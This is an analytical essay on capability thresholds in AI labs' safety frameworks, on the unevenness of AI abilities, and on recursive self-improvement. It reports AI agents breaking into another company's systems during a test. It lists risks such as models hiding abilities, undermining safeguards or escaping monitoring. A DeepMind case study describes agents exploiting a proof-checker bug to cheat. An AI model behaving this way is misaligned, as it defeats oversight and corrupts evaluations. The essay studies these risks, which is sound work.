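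It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework at the time. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026).

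Even so, this is good evidence for the single-ability argument. Astra was not a superintelligence by Bostrom's or DeepMind's definition, so a policy that applied only to superintelligence would not have restricted it.

OpenAI has since added rules that apply whatever level a model reaches. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

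### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

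CB-1 doesn't require superhuman skill. Many experts already know how to make known weapons, and the danger is that a model could help far more people do it. A threshold based on whether AI outperforms the best humans would be reached much too late to address this risk.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5 also did not cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

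Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model with restricted access, had not reached CB-2. But it said that this was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protections aimed at both levels anyway. That was sensible, since a model just below a threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

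### Abilities missing from the list

Any list of capabilities leaves out those nobody thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that some future weapons are "unknown unknowns". They also mention some foreseeable weapons that their three capabilities don't clearly cover, such as AI that reveals the positions of nuclear submarines and so weakens nuclear deterrence.

Developers can also remove an ability from the list. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, and defined its Critical level as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion because its risks did not fit OpenAI's criteria for severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. He also reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a subject of research.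 The following year, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters. Most of the effect faded within months, which lends some support to OpenAI's decision, but a threshold would have been useful before anyone knew that.

Defenders of lists can answer that new abilities are easy to add. OpenAI already has a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track as closely. It includes acting alone for long periods, hiding abilities during tests, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons. "Superintelligence" covers every ability, including those nobody has thought of, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to test for.

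Abilities can also be more dangerous together than separately. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might escape the isolation and monitoring that the company relies on to manage every other risk. Coey gives the example of a system good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging the intentions of the person asking.

Some thresholds already allow for combinations. CB-1 covers what a person and a model can do together, and OpenAI's Critical cyber level applies to a model equipped with tools. But OpenAI's two lists contain eight areas in total, which form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and no company will write a separate threshold for each. Testing whether a model can complete a whole attack is more practical, since the model will use whatever combination of abilities works.

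### Tests that models outgrow

A test becomes less informative once models get nearly everything right. According to *Section 2* of the same notes on Anthropic's policy, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of the company's tests in spring 2026. By then, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis from simple verdicts on whether a model had crossed a threshold to an overall assessment of risk.

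Saturation matters more when judging that a model is below a threshold than when judging that it has reached one. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was some evidence that it had reached the Critical level, though contamination weakened that evidence. To show that a model is still below a threshold, a company needs a test hard enough that the model fails it, because a perfect score on an easy test doesn't help.

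Harder tests exist, but they take more human effort. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and noted how much that finding depended on evaluations run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Experts can invent tasks that no model has seen, but they work slowly, and companies now release models every few weeks.

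A company can also act before test results are clear, as OpenAI did in August. gentic.news argues that thresholds tend to be judged "not crossed" because evidence of crossing them is hard to get, and it recommends intermediate warning levels. These would give a company steps to take while it was unsure, but they would also add more thresholds to dispute.

### Developers who judge themselves

The companies that set the thresholds also decide whether they have crossed them, and they make money by releasing models. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says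 the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from beginning to end. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing the specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the threshold for automated AI research.

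Independent evaluators can reduce this problem. METR has examined Anthropic's risk report, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that it questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that would go further. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* explains that under these laws, government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.

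Replacing the lists with the word "superintelligence" would not make companies more objective. Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence without saying which model he meant. Outsiders can at least check a claim that a model can break into a hardened browser, if the company lets them.

### OpenAI's proposal for a general measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", along with other evaluations. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that it could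 still monitor its models reliably.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

The text consists of $N$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time.

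A general measure might give warning of abilities that nobody put on a list. But it has the same weakness as the other single scores. Suppose half of a test text is about virology. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. So does a model that gives 1/2 to the correct tokens in the virology half and 1/8 to those in the other half. The second model predicts virology far better, but you can't see this from its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

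An essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, led to the proposal. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he also accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

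A few hours earlier, Amodei had announced a rule that restricts one use of AI and requires no measure of general intelligence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. OpenAI's proposal covers more, but perplexity can indicate a dangerous ability only if that ability usually improves along with other abilities.

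## Whether AI capabilities rise together or domain by domain

The word "superintelligence" relies on much the same assumption as OpenAI's perplexity proposal, which is that a system's abilities rise together and stay roughly level. If they do, one number describes the system well, and people lose little by arguing about one threshold. Otherwise, the word hides differences that matter for most decisions.

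"Rising together" can mean that models which do better at one task tend to do better at others, or that each model is about equally good at everything by human standards. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it has almost no bearing on the second.

### Three models and two tasks

Suppose a developer releases three models in successive years, and we score each on mathematics and office work, with 100 as the level of the best living specialist in each field. The third model has the same scores as the invented system described at the start, which was brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work.

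| Model | Mathematics | Office work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 90 | 35 | 55 |
| Third | 180 | 60 | 120 |

The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.9998, where 1 would be an exact straight line, even though the gap between a model's two scores has grown sixfold. The third model is far above the best mathematician but far below the best office worker. A statistician who saw only the correlation would conclude that a single factor accounts for practically all the differences between the models.

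A high correlation is also compatible with a closing gap. If the office scores had been 10, 70 and 178, the correlation would be exactly 1 and the gap would have shrunk from 30 to 2. Correlation depends on whether the two scores move together, not on where each one started or how far it moved.

### How the Capabilities Index turns many tests into one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Their problem was that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, quickly become too easy, so old and new models have often taken no test in common. They assume that a model's score depends on its capability and on the test's difficulty:

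$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, a single number for all its abilities.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
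- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose it gives an easy test a difficulty of 0 and a hard test a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 2. An old model that scored 88% on the easy test has a capability of 1, and a new model that scored 73% on the hard test has a capability of 2.5. We can compare the two models even though they never took the same test, because other models took both tests, and their scores show how much harder the hard test is.

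Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. These values have no natural zero or unit, so for the public index Epoch AI rescales them to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch warns that a value means nothing by itself and that the scale has no maximum. The index doesn't include people, so no value on it marks the human level or superintelligence.

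Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. A different curve in the formula would change the spacing between models but would probably change their order much less, so the index is safer for ranking models than for measuring how fast AI is accelerating.

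The single number predicts actual scores fairly well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot literally capture a model's capabilities. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

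### How much of the variation one factor captures

Researchers can also look for a common factor without assuming one in advance, most simply by comparing how different tests rank AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

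Factor analysis goes further by asking how much of the whole table of scores a few numbers could reproduce. In a common version, principal component analysis, a researcher rescales every test so that its scores have the same average and spread. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and the result people usually quote is its share of the total variation. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

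$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, the share is 84%. Even if the tests are unrelated, the share is 20% with five tests and 50% with two, so a large share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

Several groups have done this kind of analysis on AI models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used mathematics, programming and knowledge tests, and compared the result with an earlier one by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a closely related method to more models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models.

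| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | since 2023 | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, so AI abilities seem more unified than human ones in these results. But the models come from different years, and later ones are better at nearly everything. Test scores in a group of people ranging from toddlers to adults would also be highly correlated with one another, mainly because of age.

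Krakauer tried to correct for this by estimating how well a typical model of each release date would score and analysing only each model's difference from that estimate. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that is better at mathematics than is typical for its release date tends to be better at other subjects too. Some of this may reflect size, since a small model is usually worse at most things than a large one released the same month.

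Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then 80%, and then 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The last figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

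He also reports that once he removes the common factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is weak evidence of specialisation, because after we subtract a model's general level, it must be above that level on some tests and below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average of about −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. Models that did better than expected in contest mathematics also tended to do better than expected in graduate-level science and worse than expected in school arithmetic.

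The choice of tests also affects how many factors a study finds. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one earlier study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. For example, an analysis can't find a factor for running long projects if its tests don't include any.

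### Scores by ability

*A Definition of AGI* compares a model with a well-educated adult rather than with other models. It gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, so a model that matched the adult in all ten would score 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
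| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*A Definition of AGI* has evidence both that capabilities rise together and that they rise domain by domain. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every ability, as we would expect if the abilities shared a common factor, but its scores were slightly more spread out (the standard deviation rose from 2.7 points to 3.1). Its total score was more than double GPT-4's, yet it was no better at storing new memories. GPT-5's abilities are also more uneven than its scores show, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult and can't measure how far GPT-5 exceeds that level in mathematics.

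An equally weighted average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a geometric mean, as in Chojecki's index. GPT-4 got full marks in four areas of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, and its geometric mean is 6.3. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the calculation must replace it with some tiny number, and the result depends heavily on which one. Replacing the zero with 1 would give about 40. The geometric mean shows that abilities are uneven, but 6.3 is a poor measure of how uneven they are.

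### Time horizons in different domains

Another way to compare abilities is by the length of the tasks a model can handle. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It originally measured this only for software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields by reanalysing nine existing benchmarks.

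In programming, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, the leading systems at one point completed just over 40% of the tasks in one such test, OSWorld, while people completed about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task.

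In METR's result, abilities rise together but at different levels. If one horizon is 50 times shorter than another and both double every four months, the shorter one needs five or six doublings to reach the longer one's current length, so it stays about two years behind. If the two horizons started at 100 minutes and 2 minutes, after two years they would be 6,400 and 128 minutes. The lag in years and the ratio would be unchanged, but the difference in minutes would be 64 times as large. Whether the gap has widened depends on which of these measures we care about, and an employer waiting to automate a two-hour office task cares about the lag.

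Self-driving improved much more slowly than software ability. Using a different measure, METR estimated that Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its performance. In that time, a software horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 32-fold.

METR describes the results for individual benchmarks as noisy, and some benchmarks had no measurements of how long the tasks take humans. The method didn't work for video because longer videos were barely harder for models than short ones. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but few of its tests had short horizons, so it could not say whether weak areas generally catch up. In its more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

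### Models and people on the same scale in 2026

Epoch AI's index compares models with one another, but superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried adding people to the same kind of scale and found that a single number could no longer summarize ability. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ordering of difficulty fits both groups.

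The post therefore gives each model and each group of people four abilities. Every benchmark puts its own weight on each of the four, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This version predicted scores that the researchers had left out much better than a single number did. The comparison with people dates from the end of August 2026:

| Ability | Typical tests | Position of the best models |
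|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science questions, advanced mathematics | above every group of people, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks in programming and remote work | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Older question answering | reading and common-sense questions | unknown, since nobody has tested recent models |

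The models' lead over experts on science tests is large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. On a chemistry test of potentially dangerous knowledge, the figures were 80.9% and 43.3%. But the post warns that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. A chemist who knows one branch thoroughly may do badly on questions from the others, whereas a model has read about all of them. Outscoring committees of experts is therefore not evidence that the models do better science.

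The other rows are less certain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test and test-taker. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs of their calculation gave a different result, with the best models still below the average person at abstract puzzles. The analysis predates the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, so the gap on puzzles may have narrowed since.

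These results explain how both camps can cite good data. A single number is a useful summary of how AI models compare with each other, because they are built and trained in similar ways and newer ones are better at most things, but it is a poor summary of how they compare with people. A common factor among models doesn't measure their superiority over humans, just as a common factor among cars, which might combine speed, comfort and reliability, wouldn't measure their superiority over horses.

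### Whether the gaps are closing

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a direct measure of unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first express a model's result on each task relative to people, and then calculate how much those results vary:

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right), \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

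- $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of human scores on it.
- $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. The limit $C$, for example 3, stops one extreme result from dominating.
- $\bar z$ is the average of these values over all $N$ tasks.
- $J$ is the jaggedness index. It is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

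They illustrate the method with two generations of Gemini and two tests, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics ($z$) | Visual puzzles ($z$) | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and part of the improvement comes from how the tests work. The contest has 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25 on average, so it had almost no room to improve. A perfect score would give a $z$ of only 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles. Any model with perfect scores on both would therefore have a jaggedness of 0.47, even if it could also solve open problems that no human can. The limit $C$ has a similar effect on harder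 tests, because a model ten standard deviations above people counts the same as one three above.

Some gaps have closed. GPT-5 gained six points in hearing and speech and seven in reasoning, two areas where GPT-4 had scored zero. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest, but that the shortfall in mathematics was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This compares Claude with other AI models, not with people. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show which field is improving faster, because the method rescales both to match the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. The same rescaling would hide the growth of the invented gap between mathematics and office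 work.

It is harder to say whether unevenness as a whole is shrinking. A model can catch up with people in its weakest areas while getting further ahead in its strongest, and tests with a maximum score record only the catching up. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

### Why abilities are uneven

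Epoch AI's post on Claude describes two possible explanations for the common factor, and both would produce much the same correlations. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at many apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things.

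The post's title refers to a hint that our world is partly contingent. The largest component after the general factor favoured models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fitted this description were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, which didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and the post treats it as weak evidence. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries, although a skill learned in one industry could still carry over to others.

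One likely cause of unevenness is that some answers are much easier to check than others. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the behavior that led to correct ones. This works well for a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a test. It is much harder to use for managing a year-long project, since nobody can repeat the year a thousand times and grade the results. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may increase unevenness and that more varied training text might reduce it, but they did not test either idea.

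If they are right, benchmarks have a similar bias. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so they are easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The tests in a factor analysis therefore come mostly from the areas where training works best. Abilities that are expensive to score hardly appear in the data, so we can't infer from a common factor among the rest whether these abilities are rising too.

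*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) proposes that training itself makes a model's abilities uneven. Each training step changes the model in whatever way most reduces its errors, so abilities linked to common features of the data improve a lot and others improve little. The paper proves, within a mathematical model, that the more concentrated these changes are, the more unequal the gains in ability must be. The proof doesn't establish how much of the unevenness in real models arises this way.

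*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines an artificial task small enough for researchers to know every step. A network is given a board of records and must predict a category for the next board. Doing this properly requires adding certain numbers on the current board and combining one of the sums with information retained from earlier boards. Training on the prediction gave the network an uneven ability to do the sums, which explained some, but not all, of its prediction failures. A large model might similarly learn only as much of a basic skill as its training usually requires, but an experiment this simple can't establish that.

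Other weaknesses come less from the model than from how it connects to its surroundings. OSWorld reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. A better interface might fix this, so a wide gap could close within months without any increase in general ability. METR points out that inaccurate clicking may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read the underlying code of a web page.

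### What each side can claim

Defenders of general terms can claim that AI progress has been broad. A model that scores well above its predecessors on the Capabilities Index will almost certainly be better at most of the tasks people test. The index also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, even though it doesn't use them as an input. This supports using a general measure as an early warning, as OpenAI wants to do, but not relying on it alone, because even on well-covered benchmarks the index leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and that could include an unexpected ability in virology.

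Critics can claim that we can't infer from a model's general level how it compares with people in any particular field. We also can't use the general level to predict when superintelligence will arrive, since Bostrom's definition and DeepMind's both depend on the abilities that improve last. In the four-ability analysis, models have been above every group of people on the science tests since 2023, and if current trends continue, they will pass the best people at abstract puzzles in mid-2028. On that estimate, at least five years separate the first superhuman ability from the last of the three that could be forecast, and the tests don't cover work like nursing or running a company.

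## Whether automated AI research would bring the other domains along

The estimate of at least five years between AI's first superhuman ability and its last assumes that AI keeps improving at its present pace, but automated AI research could increase that pace. If AI systems that were better than people at improving AI soon produced systems that were better than people at everything else, the period when AI was superhuman in only some domains would be short, and a single word for what followed would be useful. If AI research sped up but AI's progress in medicine, law and management did not, people would live through a series of separate changes, and "superintelligence" would describe only the last of them.

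### How the loop works

Good expected a machine that could design better machines to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this loop, now usually called recursive improvement, into steps:

1. Researchers, helped by AI, find better algorithms for designing and training models.
2. With better algorithms, the same computing power produces a more capable model.
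3. The more capable model does more of the research, or does it better.
4. The developer finds the next algorithms sooner, and the loop begins again.

Many technologies help to improve themselves in this way without causing runaway progress. The stronger possibility is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no staff or chips. This is difficult to achieve because improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability) have both roughly tripled each year. Developers have therefore had to double their effort with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the same pace. Progress accelerates by itself only if a doubling of efficiency makes AI useful enough to more than double the research effort.

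On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If each point made research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, and the loop would barely sustain itself. The actual gain per point seems to have been lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only 47%.

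The calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But 9% is an average, and the recent figure could be higher. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again, each early point raised productivity by 6% and each late one by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

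### Thorstad's criticism

The pace also depends on how long each round of the loop takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further improvement. Ten rounds that each improved an AI by 50% would make it 58 times better. They would take about five months if each lasted two weeks, and ten years if each lasted a year.

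Gains may also shrink with each round. If the first round improved the AI by 50%, the second by 25%, the third by 12.5% and so on, the AI would never become 2.4 times as good as at the start.

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that it rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that leading philosophers' defences of it fail. Harris explains the reasoning behind the hypothesis in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper: a system that has improved itself once is better equipped to do so again. But the gains can still shrink if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them.

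Thorstad's criticism applies to growth by orders of magnitude. AI might need much less improvement than that to surpass people in the areas where it is still weak, so the uneven period could end quickly without a singularity. He also wrote before companies had published much about how far AI was speeding up their research, and such measurements can supply some of the support he found missing.

### DeepMind's four routes and seven frictions

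DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* treats recursive improvement as one of four possible routes to ASI, defined as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. The other three are giving AGI systems far more computing power, discovering a new kind of AI, and having huge numbers of AGI agents work together. Several of these could happen at once.

Recursive improvement can take three forms. AI can write better code and design better chips for its successors. It can produce data, proofs and tools that later models learn from, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Or groups of AI agents can specialise and use the resources they save to run more agents. The second form seems most likely to reach other domains, because the data could be about any subject, provided there is a way to tell good data from bad.

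The researchers also list what could slow or stop progress along these routes:

| Friction | How it could stall progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, and data that AI generates and filters |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI and more efficient models |
| Current methods | Large pretrained neural networks never reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
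| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Far more AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from the world directly, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test general ability above the human level fast enough | Tests written by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or public opposition limit development | Competition between companies and between countries |

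They don't claim to know which of these are serious, but they expect the growing difficulty of research to be a fairly minor friction. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. Effective computing power, which combines more chips, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after little more than a year. But the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

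The evaluation problem is harder to dismiss. The DeepMind researchers describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. A self-improving system could similarly waste its effort learning to pass faulty tests, and this is likely to be a bigger problem in most other subjects because mathematics is one of the easiest to check.

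### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the rest of the job soon takes up most of the time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes. If a research project used to take 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project is about nine times as fast. If AI speeds up only 50 days' worth by the same factor, the project is about twice as fast.

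| Share of the work sped up 100-fold | Days the project now takes | Overall speed-up | Limit if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 | none |

Automating the last tenth of the work speeds up research far more than automating the first nine tenths. So even if AI took over research tasks at a steady rate, progress could look modest for years and then jump. In the 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that AI able to automate all AI research might make software progress ten times faster, unless something like diminishing returns prevented it. By the formula, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work to produce a tenfold gain.

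Large gains can still come before full automation. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk report.

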